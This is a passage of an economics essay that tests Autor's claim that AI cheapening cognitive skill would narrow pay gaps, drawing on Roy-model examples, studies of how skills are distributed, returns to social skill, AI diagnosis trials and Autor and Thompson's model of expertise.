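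In the single-occupation model, low earners gain a lot because most of them were paid less for weak cognitive skill, and that penalty has shrunk. When workers can choose their occupation, most people with weak cognitive skill already work in care, where it doesn't lower their pay, so cheaper cognition hardly helps them. Nearly all the narrowing then comes from lower pay at the top. Both rows also assume that the average worker's wage stays at $20, but the model determines only the gaps between wages, so that wage could rise or fall.

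Being able to switch jobs also protects high earners a little. Someone one standard deviation above average in both skills earns $33 in analysis before the change. Afterwards analysis would pay $22, so this person switches to care and earns $23. The example assumes that switching costs nothing and that newcomers don't push down pay in care. A 50-year-old lawyer who had to retrain as a nurse might do considerably worse.

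Which occupation people choose depends on how their skills are related. According to Hotz's notes, when average pay in two occupations is similar, people who are good at both jobs gather in the one with the wider spread of pay if the correlation between the two abilities exceeds the narrower spread divided by the wider one. Before the change, log pay has a standard deviation of 0.5 in analysis and 0.15 in care, so the correlation must exceed 0.3. If it is 0.5, analysts are on average better than the general population at both jobs, and care workers are worse at both. Once bC falls to 0.1, the standard deviation of log pay in analysis falls to 0.1 and the threshold rises to 0.67. A correlation of 0.5 is then too low, so each occupation attracts the people who are especially good at it. In that case, automating cognitive skills would improve the quality of care, because people who are good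 with patients would stop leaving for better-paid desk jobs.

Job choice also makes the change harder to see in wage statistics. Suppose pay for all analysis falls by 26 per cent, with no change in bC. The share of workers in analysis then drops from 50 to 28 per cent. The formulas in *The Roy Model and the Generalized Roy Model* (Heckman, 2021) imply that the typical pay of those who remain falls by only about 10 per cent, because the weaker analysts leave. A researcher who tracked average pay in the occupation would miss more than half of the 26 per cent fall. The 90/10 ratio for the whole workforce would drop from 2.1 to about 1.7 as people moved into care, where pay varies less.

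Real jobs are more complicated than hunting and fishing. Autor and Handel treat each occupation as a bundle of tasks that a worker must perform together. Flight attendants, for example, deal with passengers and do physical work, and they cannot sell the two abilities separately to different employers. Each occupation therefore has its own price for each skill, and no single bC applies to the whole economy. When Autor and Handel surveyed American workers about their tasks, people in the same occupation reported quite different ones, and those differences helped to predict their pay. The results gave the Roy model qualified support. If AI reduced the reward for cognitive skill in law but not in surgery, people with strong cognitive skills could choose occupations that still rewarded them, and overall pay gaps would narrow less than the lower reward in law alone would suggest.

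### Conditions for the argument to hold

For cheaper cognition to narrow pay in this framework, all of the following have to be true.

1. Being one standard deviation better at cognitive work currently brings much more extra pay than being one standard deviation better at anything else.
2. AI lowers the reward for being better at cognitive work, and does not only lower the price of the work.
3. Differences in cognitive skill, including skill in using AI, do not grow fast enough to cancel the lower reward.
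4. The rewards for emotional, physical or other skills do not rise enough to replace the inequality that cognition used to cause.
5. Differences in skill account for most of the inequality in pay. People with identical skills earn different amounts because of their employer, where they live or plain luck. If such things added 0.1 to the variance in the worked example, the 90/10 ratio would fall from 5.0 to 2.7, instead of from 4.0 to 1.8.
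6. Workers who leave cognitive jobs do not crowd into low-paid ones and drive wages there down further.

The fourth and sixth conditions concern prices, which the worked example assumes. In a real economy, prices depend on how many people have each skill and how employers combine those skills. In Costrell and Loury's (2004) model, jobs at different levels depend on one another and wages adjust to the supply of ability. If employers can substitute moderately between jobs, a wider spread of ability always narrows the gap between the highest and lowest wages. The variance formula gives the opposite result when prices stay fixed.

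## Are cognitive skills really spread more widely than physical and emotional ones?

The worked example gave cognitive skill more than three times the spread of emotional or physical skill only because Autor's reported remark implies something similar. Researchers have been trying to measure such differences for about a century, and their results support a narrower claim. People differ enormously in specialised knowledge, and output varies more between workers in jobs that require a lot of thinking. There is much less reason to believe that people differ more in reasoning ability than in strength or in how well they deal with others.

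### Why test scores cannot settle the question

The bell curve of IQ scores, the standard measure of general mental ability, isn't evidence against the idea that cognitive skills are unusually unequal, because test designers create that curve. They try the test on a large sample, rank the results and convert the ranks into scores that fit a normal distribution. The person in the middle gets 100, and someone who does better than 84 per cent of the sample gets 115, however many more questions that person answered correctly. The same procedure would turn even very unequal quantities, such as the fortunes of billionaires, into a bell curve.

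The designers of IQ tests also choose how widely the scores spread. The Wechsler scale has a standard deviation of 15 and the Stanford-Binet test has one of 16, according to *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients*, a review of research on an inherited metabolic disorder. This doesn't mean that people who take the Stanford-Binet differ more from one another. Similarly, someone with an IQ of 130 isn't twice as intelligent as someone with an IQ of 65. Adding 100 to every score would leave the ranking unchanged, but these two people would then score 230 and 165, and the ratio between their scores would fall from 2 to 1.4.

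The OECD's adult skills survey has the same limitation, because it reports literacy and numeracy on scales from 0 to 500 whose units mean nothing outside the survey. Researchers can use it to check whether numeracy varies more in the United States than in Sweden, but they can't compare the spread of numeracy with that of kindness. Comparing different skills requires a common measure, and researchers have tried physical units, the amount of work people get done, and pay.

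### Strength, speed and learning

Kilograms and metres have a true zero, so ratios between them make sense. A person who squeezes a grip meter with a force of 50 kilograms squeezes twice as hard as someone who manages 25. In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later devised the IQ scale that bears his name, tried to compare mental and physical traits using such ratios. He drew on about ninety sets of measurements, which covered from some 200 to nearly 100,000 people each. For each trait, he ranked people from lowest to highest and divided the value for the 999th person in every thousand by the value for the 2nd.

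| Trait | Highest value divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| IQ | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

The most demanding mental task has the widest range, which fits Autor's premise. But Wechsler was more impressed by how small the ratios were, and concluded that people differ less than most of us suppose, both mentally and physically.

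William Stephenson, a psychologist who reviewed the book, doubted that the mental ratios meant much. He pointed to an intelligence test that University College London gave to some 400 students a year. Scores near the two ends were 50 and 400, a ratio of eight. He argued that the gap would grow with more time and more questions, because the strongest students would keep solving problems while the weakest would still solve hardly any. It all depended, he wrote, on what one takes to be the "units of amount".

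His objection applies to physical skills too. The best jumpers in Wechsler's data cleared about twice the height of the worst, but the number of press-ups adults can do ranges from none to more than a hundred. Wechsler had defended his approach by comparing mental capacity to the volume of a skull or a pair of lungs. In Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, the psychologist Eric Turkheimer rejects Wechsler's conclusion. A litre of air is the same amount in anyone's lungs, but nobody has found a comparable unit for intelligence.

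### How much work people get done

Employers pay for work, and work can often be counted. Hunter, Schmidt and Judiesch (1990), in *Individual differences in output variability as a function of job complexity*, compared how much output varies between people in the same job. They grouped jobs by complexity, meaning how much information the worker has to process. They corrected for measurement error, which exaggerates the differences between workers, and for the narrow range of people in some samples, which makes those differences look smaller.

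The standard deviation of output was about 19 per cent of the average in jobs of low complexity, 32 per cent in jobs of medium complexity and 48 per cent in the most complex jobs. In a simple job, a worker one standard deviation above average therefore produces about one and a half times as much as a worker one standard deviation below. In a complex job, the ratio is nearly three to one.

This is good evidence that performance varies more in cognitively demanding work, but it doesn't establish that cognitive *skill* varies more. A cashier can serve only the customers who arrive, and nobody on an assembly line can work faster than the line. People in simple jobs may therefore differ widely in ability without it showing in their output, as it can in complex jobs.

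Hunter and his co-authors left sales jobs out of those three figures and found that output varied considerably more in sales. Selling depends on persuasion, an emotional skill, and if the remark is right, emotional skills should vary only modestly. Part of the variation in sales must come from luck and from who gets the richest customers, so the result doesn't show that persuasiveness is more unequal than reasoning, but it does make it hard to assume the opposite.

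Output can be far more unequal than this when one person's work can reach an unlimited number of customers. *How much do people differ in productivity* (2021), a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, reports that the top tenth of workers in many ordinary jobs produce about a quarter of the total output. In fields such as publishing, science and business start-ups, the top tenth account for between a third and nearly all of the sales, citations or profits. Among founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, around 1 per cent hold 80 per cent of the equity. These are mostly cognitive fields, but the size of the market accounts for much of the inequality. Even the best surgeon can operate on only one patient at a time, whereas the best surgery textbook can be sold to every medical student.

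### Do a few stars do most of the work?

Part of Autor's reported contrast was that physical and emotional skills roughly follow a bell curve, while cognitive skills do not. In *The Best and the Rest* (2012), the management researchers O'Boyle and Aguinis examined 198 sets of performance data on 633,263 researchers, entertainers, politicians and athletes. They tested whether each set looked more like a bell curve, or normal distribution, or a *Pareto distribution*. In a Pareto distribution, most people produce little, a few produce an enormous amount, and extreme cases are far more common than in a bell curve.

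The Pareto distribution fitted better than a bell curve in 186 of the 198 sets, or 94 per cent. Under a bell curve, about 35 of the 25,006 agricultural researchers would have published ten or more papers in leading journals over the period, but 460 did. Of the 3,313 Grammy nominees, five would have had more than ten nominations, but 64 did.

Athletes' records had the same lopsided shape, so the pattern isn't specific to cognitive work. A Pareto distribution fitted better than a normal distribution in 42 of the 43 sets of sporting achievements, which included home runs, goals and swimming medals, among other things. If lopsided results proved that the underlying skill was unevenly spread, physical skill would be as unevenly spread as scientific skill.

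O'Boyle and Aguinis's data probably don't prove that performance follows a Pareto distribution in either research or sport. They counted researchers only if they had published at least once in one of their field's top five journals, and some of the sporting data covered only leading players. This kind of selection can make a symmetric distribution look lopsided. Men's heights as a whole follow a bell curve, but among men taller than six foot four, most are just over that height and a few are much taller. O'Boyle and Aguinis also compared the data with only the normal and Pareto distributions, and data can fit a Pareto distribution better than a normal one without fitting either well.

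Beck, Beatty and Sackett (2014) replied in *On the Distribution of Job Performance* that the extreme results may have come from the choice of measures. They argued that conclusions about the distribution of job performance require a measure that reflects what workers do and combines several kinds of behaviour. They concluded that performance measured this way is normally distributed, though they did not dispute that publications and prizes are very unequal. The two sides were largely measuring different things, and both matter for wages because some employers pay for conduct and others for results.

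O'Boyle and Aguinis then asked why results become so unequal. With two other researchers, they analyzed 229 datasets, this time including sales and manufacturing, in *Cumulative Advantage* (Aguinis et al., 2016). They argue that small early differences compound. In American football, a receiver who has caught many passes gets more thrown to him, so he catches still more without becoming any faster. A scientist with a strong early record finds better collaborators and perhaps more lenient editors.

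In their data, extreme distributions were more likely in complex jobs and in jobs where workers had more freedom over how to work. They were less likely where something limited how much one person could produce. But complexity was not associated with a larger share of star performers. If cumulative advantage explains much of the inequality in results, established scientists would still have better collaborators and reputations even if AI gave every scientist the same knowledge.

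### Pay as the yardstick

For an argument about pay, the most useful measure of a skill's spread is the spread of wages it produces. The adult skills survey helps measure this, even though its units are arbitrary. In the United States, one standard deviation of numeracy carries a 28 per cent wage premium. In the wage equation, that makes the product of price and spread about 0.25, half the value the worked example assumed for cognitive skill.

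A difference of that size would by itself produce a variance of about 0.06 in log wages. Erosa and colleagues put the variance for American men around 2010 at 0.49, so numeracy would account for roughly an eighth of it. At the 18 per cent average for all 22 countries, numeracy would produce less than half as much variance. These estimates are rough because they combine surveys of different groups. They also leave out most of what people know, since the survey tests everyday arithmetic and reading. An anaesthetist and a good bookkeeper might get the same score, even though the anaesthetist would earn several times as much.

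*Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) estimates specialised skills without testing anybody. Suppose that software engineers write code, while economists write both code and prose. If the same person has worked in both jobs, her pay as an engineer shows how well she codes. Once that is known, her pay as an economist shows how well she writes. Someone who has only been an economist also provides a clue, because he would presumably have become an engineer if he coded well enough to earn more that way.

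The two economists applied this reasoning to the pay and job histories in a long-running survey of Americans who were young in 1979. They sorted about 19,000 descriptions of work into 38 kinds of task and used a language model to estimate how much time workers in each occupation spend on each kind. They found that skill varied more in the tasks most exposed to language models than in those most exposed to industrial robots.

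That is the closest thing to direct confirmation of Autor's premise, since the first group is largely information processing and robots mostly do physical work. But it covers only part of the premise. The exposed tasks are typical of financial clerks and record clerks, who are not the highly paid experts Autor usually has in mind, and robots don't comfort patients, so the comparison provides little evidence about emotional skills. The method also depends heavily on assuming that people choose jobs that suit their skills. Workers spend more than half their time on a single kind of task in only 2 per cent of occupations, so the researchers almost never see one skill being paid for on its own.

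### Skill with other people

The premise is weakest for emotional skills, which are the hardest to measure. Questionnaires that ask people how kind or persuasive they are have arbitrary units, as IQ tests do, and people may flatter themselves. Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, looked for the effects of social skill instead. They tested people individually, assigned each person at random to several teams, and predicted each team's performance from its members' individual scores. Some people's teams consistently did better than predicted. Because teammates were assigned at random, having good teammates is unlikely to explain this pattern.

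These "team players" scored higher than others on an established test of social intelligence but did not differ in IQ, personality, education or gender. Weidmann and Deming combined the test scores with each person's effect on teams into a single measure of social skill. They found that social skill improved a team's performance about as much as IQ did. In the worked example, by contrast, one standard deviation of cognitive skill was worth more than three times as much as one of emotional skill.

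The experiment may overstate the importance of social skill, since part of the measure comes from how well people's teams performed. Working in an experimental team is also very different from nursing or negotiating, and the study measured performance rather than pay. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people barely differ in social skill, or that the differences barely matter.

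Weidmann and Deming's experiment also suggests why differences in emotional skills might not show up in wages. They found some evidence that team players get their teammates to try harder. If so, part of a team player's contribution appears as somebody else's work, and a manager who judges people one by one will credit the wrong person. Emotional skills could look evenly spread in pay data because employers have trouble telling who has them. Wage trends give more direct evidence than an experiment can of how far employers have begun to pay more for social skill.

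### Ability and accumulated knowledge

Most of the confusion about the premise arises because "cognitive skills" covers both the ability to reason and the knowledge people build up by using it. IQ tests mix the two. The verbal part of the Wechsler scale draws on what people have learned, while the performance part relies more on solving unfamiliar puzzles. The evidence on computers that Bigoni and colleagues cite suggests that reasoning and knowledge are also treated differently in the labour market.

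Modest differences in ability can grow into large differences in knowledge. Suppose one person learns 20 per cent faster than another, therefore enjoys studying, and spends 10,000 hours learning a profession while the other spends 2,000 hours learning a trade. The first will have learned six times as much in total. The gap within a particular field is usually even wider. Most adults know nothing about how to anaesthetise a patient, for example, so we can't express the difference between their knowledge and an anaesthetist's as a ratio.

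Wechsler similarly saw genius as a slight advantage in capacity that leads to an enormous advantage in achievement. Stephenson went further in his review, arguing that most people of good intelligence could reach a high level in medicine or mathematics with sound training. On that view, knowledge is unequal largely because people spend their time learning different things, and because schools and professions train only some people.

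This also explains why ordinary physical and emotional skills might vary less from person to person. Nearly everyone has practised walking, lifting, reading faces and calming people down since early childhood, while hardly anyone has practised tax law. But physical and emotional skills that take years of special training, such as a concert violinist's dexterity or a hostage negotiator's ability to keep a frightened man talking, are as rare as a tax lawyer's knowledge. The skills that vary most are the specialised ones, and in rich countries those happen to consist mostly of knowledge.

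Autor's argument works better if the premise is about formal knowledge rather than inborn ability, because formal knowledge is the part of professional work he thinks AI can supply. That premise leaves open how evenly people share the ability to apply the knowledge.

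## Which human skills would still earn a premium?

If AI supplies formal knowledge, employers will pay people for whatever else their jobs require. The main candidates are judgement, emotional skill, physical skill and the ability to direct AI. Autor's argument depends on AI not taking over these skills. If it did, pay might become equal only because nobody's work was worth much. The argument also depends on the people who are best at these skills not earning far more than everyone else.

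### Judgement

In Issues in Science and Technology's *How Is AI Shaping the Future of Work?*, Autor describes expert work as making high-stakes decisions that usually have no single correct answer. Employers increasingly want people who can do this. In *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, Deming (2021) searched American job advertisements for terms such as "problem-solving" and "prioritizing". The share of jobs requiring decision-making rose from 6 per cent in 1960 to 34 per cent in 2018, and nearly half of the increase came after 2007. Most of the increase occurred within occupations, so growth in the number of managers does not fully explain it. The older advertisements come from three newspapers and the newer ones from a database of vacancies, so the sixty-year comparison is rougher than the recent one.

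Deming treats each decision as a prediction about which action will work best. A doctor deciding whether to operate has to weigh the patient's risk factors, the equipment and the skill of her colleagues, and she does this better if she has seen similar cases. The more cases vary, the longer newcomers take to see enough of them to catch up. This would help explain why the earnings of full-time American workers peaked in their late thirties in 1960 but in their mid-fifties by 2017. Deming estimates that the growth of decision-intensive jobs accounts for nearly half of the change since 1980 in how earnings rise with age.

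On this evidence, a premium for judgement would do little to make pay more equal. It would favour experienced workers, and the rewards of decision-intensive jobs have grown more for people with high cognitive ability. But machines that learn from examples also make predictions, and they can study far more cases than a doctor sees in a lifetime. Deming expected them to get better at replacing people as data improved, possibly with larger effects in occupations where experience had mattered more.

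Medicine has since provided a test. In October 2026 the journal *Science* published a study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). In this system, several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and challenge one another's before it settles on an answer. Both the system and the physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. The system correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, reports that the doctors scored 22 per cent without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches. On American emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the doctors 47.

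The doctors were generalists, and Park notes that hospitals normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) also points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would fare better. An earlier study by researchers at Harvard Medical School and a Boston hospital did use real emergency cases. The researchers found that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors in both diagnosing patients and deciding how to manage their care, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing patients* (2026).

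These results suggest that AI will supply more than the knowledge part of work. Choosing the next question, deciding which test is worth its cost and settling on a diagnosis all involve applying knowledge to a particular patient. Autor calls this translational expertise and expects people to keep doing it. If machines can do it too, good diagnosticians lose more of their advantage than his argument assumes, and pay gaps within medicine could narrow further. But the nurse in his hopeful scenario would contribute less judgement than he imagines. She would still examine patients, notice what they leave out and persuade them to take their tablets, so her pay would depend more on her physical and emotional skills.

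### Emotional skill

Until recently, economists thought that machines were especially bad at dealing with people. IZA World of Labor's *How is new technology changing job design?* says that computers cannot empathise with customers, inspire employees or communicate with subtlety. Deming's *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market* (2017) explains why social skills might become more valuable as machines take over other work. Colleagues gain by dividing tasks according to what each does best, much as countries gain from trade, but coordinating the work takes time and effort. People with good social skills can coordinate with less of both. Their skills matter most in jobs with varied and unpredictable tasks, which computers had not taken over.

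American employment shifted in the direction this theory predicts. Between 1980 and 2012, jobs that require a lot of social skill grew by nearly 12 percentage points as a share of the workforce. Jobs that require a lot of mathematics but little social skill shrank by 3.3 points. Hourly pay in those shrinking jobs rose by about 6 per cent, compared with 26 per cent in jobs that require a lot of both.

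Deming tested whether employers were paying more for the skill itself by comparing Americans aged 25 to 33 in the late 1980s and early 1990s with Americans of the same ages between 2004 and 2012. *The rising return to non-cognitive skill* (Edin, Fredriksson and colleagues, 2018) made a similar comparison for Swedish men aged 38 to 42, using scores from compulsory military assessments. The table shows the extra pay associated with scoring one standard deviation higher on each skill.

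| Group | Skill | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young Americans in full-time work | Social | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Young Americans in full-time work | Cognitive | 20.3% | 15.1% |
| Swedish men in the private sector, 1992 and 2013 | Teamwork and leadership | about 7% | about 14% |

The American figures support Autor's argument. In the wage equation, a skill's contribution to inequality depends on the square of its reward. The fall in the reward for cognitive skill therefore lowers the variance of log wages by about 0.018, while the rise in the reward for social skill raises it by only about 0.001, roughly a twentieth as much.

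The Swedish figures are much less favourable. Edin and colleagues calculate that the rising reward for teamwork and leadership accounts for 43 per cent of the growth in the pay gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles from 1995 to 2010, and for 60 per cent of the growth in inequality in the upper half of the distribution. Changes in the reward for cognitive skill would on their own have narrowed the pay gap. Among men with similar education, teamwork and leadership paid better than cognitive skill, according to the published version of the study, *The Rising Return to Noncognitive Skill* (2022).

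Measurement probably explains part of the difference between the countries. Deming's comparison over time relied only on people's own descriptions of how shy or outgoing they were, while in Sweden a psychologist interviewed each man for about 25 minutes. A poor measure makes a skill look less valuable than it is, so the Swedish estimate is probably closer to the truth, though it covers only men and includes leadership as well as kindness. The Swedish estimate is still far below the two thirds that the worked example required for emotional skill to cancel the effect of cheaper cognition, but that example also exaggerated the reward for cognitive skill.

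Navarini (2026), in *Changes in Returns to Multidimensional Skills across Cohorts*, found a similar pattern in more recent German data. The study measured skills at age 17 and compared the starting wages of people born from 1987 to 1995 with those of people born from 1996 to 2003. The direct reward for one standard deviation of social skill was 6.5 percentage points higher in the younger group. But diligence, which is as much a human trait as sociability, lost value. Its reward fell by about 10 points among people with weak cognitive skills, probably because many of them had found steady work in routine jobs that were disappearing.

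None of these studies can show what happens to the value of social skill once AI supplies the reasoning. *The Growing Importance of Social Skills for Labor Market Outcomes* (Kim and Kwon, 2024) found that the increase in the reward for social skill in the United States went largely to college-educated workers. One explanation, from Deming's theory, is that coordinating people is worth more when each of them produces more. If AI made less educated workers more productive, their social skills might start to earn a premium too. But colleagues gain from dividing work only because they are good at different things. If AI made every worker adequate at every task, they would have less reason to divide the work, and social skill could lose value inside teams.

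In *Dimensions of skill* (Autor, 2026), lecture slides from February, Autor tells his students that interpersonal skills "matter greatly and may be rising in importance", and he shows them the Swedish results. The slides also include Jokela and colleagues' study of Finnish conscripts. Men born in 1976 scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than men born in 1962 on sociability, self-confidence and wanting to lead. The correlation between these traits and later earnings hardly changed, even though a larger supply ought to reduce the premium.

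AI may reduce the premium more effectively than a larger supply of sociable people would. According to IZA World of Labor, machine learning is improving computers' performance even on some social tasks, those that involve language. Persuasion depends heavily on language, and it counts as an emotional skill under most definitions, including the one Autor's argument requires. It is also among the best paid, since salespeople and negotiators can earn a great deal by being slightly better than their rivals. If AI could persuade as well as they do, that advantage would shrink.

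A charity can measure persuasion by the money it raises, so it has little reason to care whether a person or a machine did the persuading. But a patient who wants comfort may care very much, and some customers will probably keep paying for human company even when a machine says the right things. If they simply want a person, though, nearly every worker can offer that, so it would be unlikely to earn anyone much of a premium. The emotional skills safest from AI may therefore also be the most evenly paid, which would help equality but do little for carers' wages.

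### Physical skill

Robots work best in surroundings arranged for them, such as a car assembly line. Manual work elsewhere has been harder to automate because it takes fine coordination and the ability to see, interpret and move through unfamiliar places. IZA World of Labor reports that machine learning has improved machines' vision, dexterity and mobility. Driving is the clearest example. In 2003 economists still counted it among the tasks nobody knew how to program, but companies now run driverless taxis for paying passengers in several American cities.

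Autor's view that hands-on work will need people for decades is plausible. A driverless taxi keeps to mapped roads and its passengers get in and out by themselves, whereas a plumber finds different pipes in every house and a care assistant may have to lift a frightened person who moves without warning. Robots also spread more slowly than software. A hospital could start using a diagnostic program on its existing computers, but a robot that helps patients out of bed has to be built, bought and made safe around frail people. However, Autor's view is a forecast about engineering, and similar forecasts about driving were too cautious about what machines could do.

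Customers pay skilled tradespeople for knowledge as well as dexterity. Autor told Issues in Science and Technology that AI could help people in repair and construction take on more complex jobs, and that the trades have too few workers, many of them older. Electricians' pay could therefore rise for some years while office professionals' pay stagnated, which would narrow the gap between them. Higher pay would also attract apprentices, which might end the shortage.

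### One performer, many customers

Small differences in skill can lead to enormous differences in pay. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained how in a 1981 article on superstars. A worker's earnings are the price each customer pays multiplied by the number of customers, and being better at the job can raise both.

Suppose two mathematics teachers each have a class of 30, and one teacher's pupils learn 5 per cent more. If parents pay $105 a pupil for the better teacher and $100 for the other, the teachers earn $3,150 and $3,000. If both instead record their lessons and sell them for $20 each to a combined 100,000 pupils, and four fifths of the pupils choose the slightly better course, its teacher earns $1.6 million and the other earns $400,000. The better teacher now earns four times as much, although the difference in skill is still 5 per cent.

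Rosen's superstar mechanism requires two conditions. Customers must prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and serving an extra customer must take the performer little extra time or effort. Care meets the first condition, since nobody would accept two clumsy nurses as a substitute for a gentle one. It doesn't meet the second, because a nurse can wash only one patient at a time. Plumbers and hairdressers also serve one customer at a time. Working hours limit how much the best of these workers can earn, so the mechanism largely doesn't apply to hands-on work, and the modest spread in skill that Autor reportedly has in mind would produce a modest spread in pay.

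A manager who is good with people can raise the output of everyone who reports to her, so a small advantage in leadership is worth more in a larger organisation. This may be why Edin and colleagues found that the reward for teamwork and leadership rose most at the top of the wage distribution. A care company could pay its assistants almost identical wages and still compete for a chief executive. Therapists and teachers could also reach much larger markets by licensing their methods to an app. If robots learned manual skills by copying the best craftsmen, one person's dexterity could be sold everywhere, though the robot's owner might collect most of the money.

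### AI and the most able thinkers

Directing AI is itself largely a cognitive skill, because it involves deciding which problems are worth solving, dividing the work among machines and noticing when the results are wrong. Autor asks in his slides whether work is better understood as accomplishing tasks or as choosing among them. Economists have long studied the ability to choose among tasks in farming, and Deming notes that educated farmers tend to adopt new technologies more readily. If directing AI pays well and people differ greatly at it, wider access to knowledge would shift the premium from one cognitive skill to another.

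This is the main reason to think AI will widen pay gaps, acting as what Bigoni and colleagues call an amplifier. The hours in a day have always limited how much the best scientist or lawyer can do. With AI doing the drafting and calculation, she could pursue many more projects, and each would benefit from her better choice of what to attempt. In professions where people once served a few clients at a time, one person could serve many, as a teacher can with recorded lessons.

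However, higher output at the top raises the 90/10 pay ratio only if AI helps the ablest people proportionally more or lets them take customers from everyone else. If AI multiplies everybody's output by ten, the gap in dollars may grow, but the ratio stays the same.

The best evidence that automation could raise the premium on good judgement comes from Deming's work on decisions. As computers took over routine tasks, the rewards of decision-intensive work grew most for people with high cognitive ability, who were left with the part of the job they did best. But his data end before generative AI, when machines could not make those decisions. The diagnosis studies suggest that in some fields they now can, and a doctor's superior judgement earns no premium if the hospital gets better decisions without it.

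Wage data give the amplifier view only limited support. IZA World of Labor cites research in which AI raised the pay of computer scientists and statisticians who develop it, but had no significant effect on the pay of other middle- and high-skilled workers who use it. The wage premium for cognitive test scores was smaller in the later of Deming's two groups of young Americans than in the earlier one, and in Sweden it has fallen since 2000. The American college premium has also shrunk since 2022, according to research excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). All of these findings are averages over large groups. Superstar effects would appear first among the few best people in each field, whose pay could rise sharply without changing the average graduate's wage much.

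## What happens to pay when the automated part of a job is the expert part?

Averages can also hide opposite changes in similar jobs. In 1980, American inventory clerks earned about $14.30 an hour after adjusting for inflation, slightly more than accounting clerks, who earned $13.07. Both spent much of the day following rules. Inventory clerks checked stock against specifications and worked out prices, while accounting clerks recorded transactions and reconciled bank statements. Computers then took over many of these tasks in both jobs. By 2018, accounting clerks earned 39 per cent more than in 1980, but there were about a third fewer of them. Inventory clerks earned 13 per cent less, and their number had nearly tripled.

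In *Expertise*, Autor and Neil Thompson (2025), who studies the economics of computing at MIT, attribute the difference to the tasks computers left for people. Accounting clerks lost mostly simple bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving, which takes training. Inventory clerks lost the calculations and record-keeping and kept the counting, stocking and weighing, which nearly anyone can do. This theory is much more developed than the remark about bell curves, and it depends on who is able to enter an occupation.

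### Expertise and decision support

In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024), an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Autor argues, as in his OpenAI talk, that expertise earns a premium only if it is both useful and scarce. On scarcity, he writes that "if everyone is an expert, no one is an expert." He also extends his comparison of air traffic controllers with crossing guards to show that experts can compete for ordinary work but not the reverse. If a city suddenly needed more crossing guards, most controllers could do the job, but crossing guards could not replace controllers.

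Autor begins his essay by explaining why computers didn't flatten hierarchies the way many people expected. They were supposed to do it by giving everyone the same information, but information is only an input to decisions, and professionals make the decisions in most high-stakes fields. Easier access to information therefore did little for people who weren't allowed, or weren't able, to make those decisions.

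Autor thinks AI could reverse this because it can help with the decision itself. He has in mind *decision support*, software that guides a worker through a case as it unfolds and warns of mistakes. He hopes these tools will open professional work to people with less training, which would also make it cheaper for customers. He cites estimates that over four decades the price of health care rose by about 200 per cent relative to American household incomes, and that of education by about 600 per cent, partly because expert labour had become so expensive.

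Autor's main example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with an additional master's degree who can diagnose patients, interpret tests and prescribe drugs, which only doctors used to do. In the early 1960s a group of American nurses and doctors saw that primary care doctors were scarce and that nurses could do more than their jobs allowed, so they created the occupation. Electronic records later helped nurse practitioners make better decisions. Their number nearly tripled between 2011 and 2022, to about 224,000, and their median pay reached $125,900. Autor (2024), in *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, a version of the essay with references, warns that consistent figures on the occupation are hard to find.

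The growth of nurse practitioners shows that a society can reassign expert work on a large scale without AI, but it is weaker evidence about inequality. Autor gives no figures for how doctors' pay changed as the number of nurse practitioners grew. Nurse practitioners also earn nearly four times as much as crossing guards, so their rise narrows the gap between the top and the upper middle, but not the gap between either group and the bottom.

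### Two routes to more equal pay

Automating cognitive skills would narrow pay gaps by making knowledge less valuable, while decision-support tools would narrow them by letting more people make good decisions. Doctors would lose some of their pay advantage either way, but middle earners would be paid less in the first case and more in the second.

If cognitive skills lose their value, a nurse's years of study are worth less, and her pay should fall towards that of a care assistant with little training. If decision support works as Autor hopes, her pay should instead rise further above the care assistant's, because her training qualifies her to use it and so becomes more valuable. Pay for mid-level occupations is therefore a better test of which process is under way than the overall spread of wages.

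People with no medical training would gain from decision support mainly as patients, by paying less for treatment. Experiments have begun to test whether people learn anything lasting from such tools.

### A ladder of expertise

Autor and Thompson model entry into occupations by placing workers evenly along a scale of expertise from 0 to 1. A worker at 0.6 can do any expert task up to 0.6 and none above it. Anybody can do generic tasks, such as greeting customers. Every occupation combines some generic tasks with all the expert tasks up to its hardest one, and each worker in it must do every task that machines cannot.

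Machines start at the bottom of the ladder and climb. A worker can enter an occupation if

max(e, I) ≥ φ

where e is the worker's expertise, I is the height machines have reached and φ (phi) is the occupation's hardest task. Consider an occupation whose hardest task is at 0.4, so that 60 per cent of workers qualify. While machines climb from 0 to just under 0.4, the same 60 per cent qualify. Machines do more and more of the supporting work, each worker produces more, and pay rises. When machines reach 0.4 they take the last expert task. Everyone now qualifies, workers arrive from other unskilled jobs, and pay drops to the basic wage that all such jobs pay.

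Autor and Thompson assume in their charts that machines are 15 times as productive as people at the tasks machines can do. The wages below come from their equations with the same values. The dollar scale is arbitrary, with the lowest wage in the first row set to $15.

| Height machines have reached | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | 90/10 ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $15 | $19 | $22 | 1.4 |
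| 0.4 | $20 | $29 | $36 | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | $24 | $24 | $49 | 2.0 |

The median worker's pay rises a great deal until machines pass the middle of the ladder, then falls to the basic wage. When machines reach the occupation at 0.4, its workforce nearly triples and its pay falls by almost 30 per cent. Each advance in machines raises total output but leaves someone worse off.

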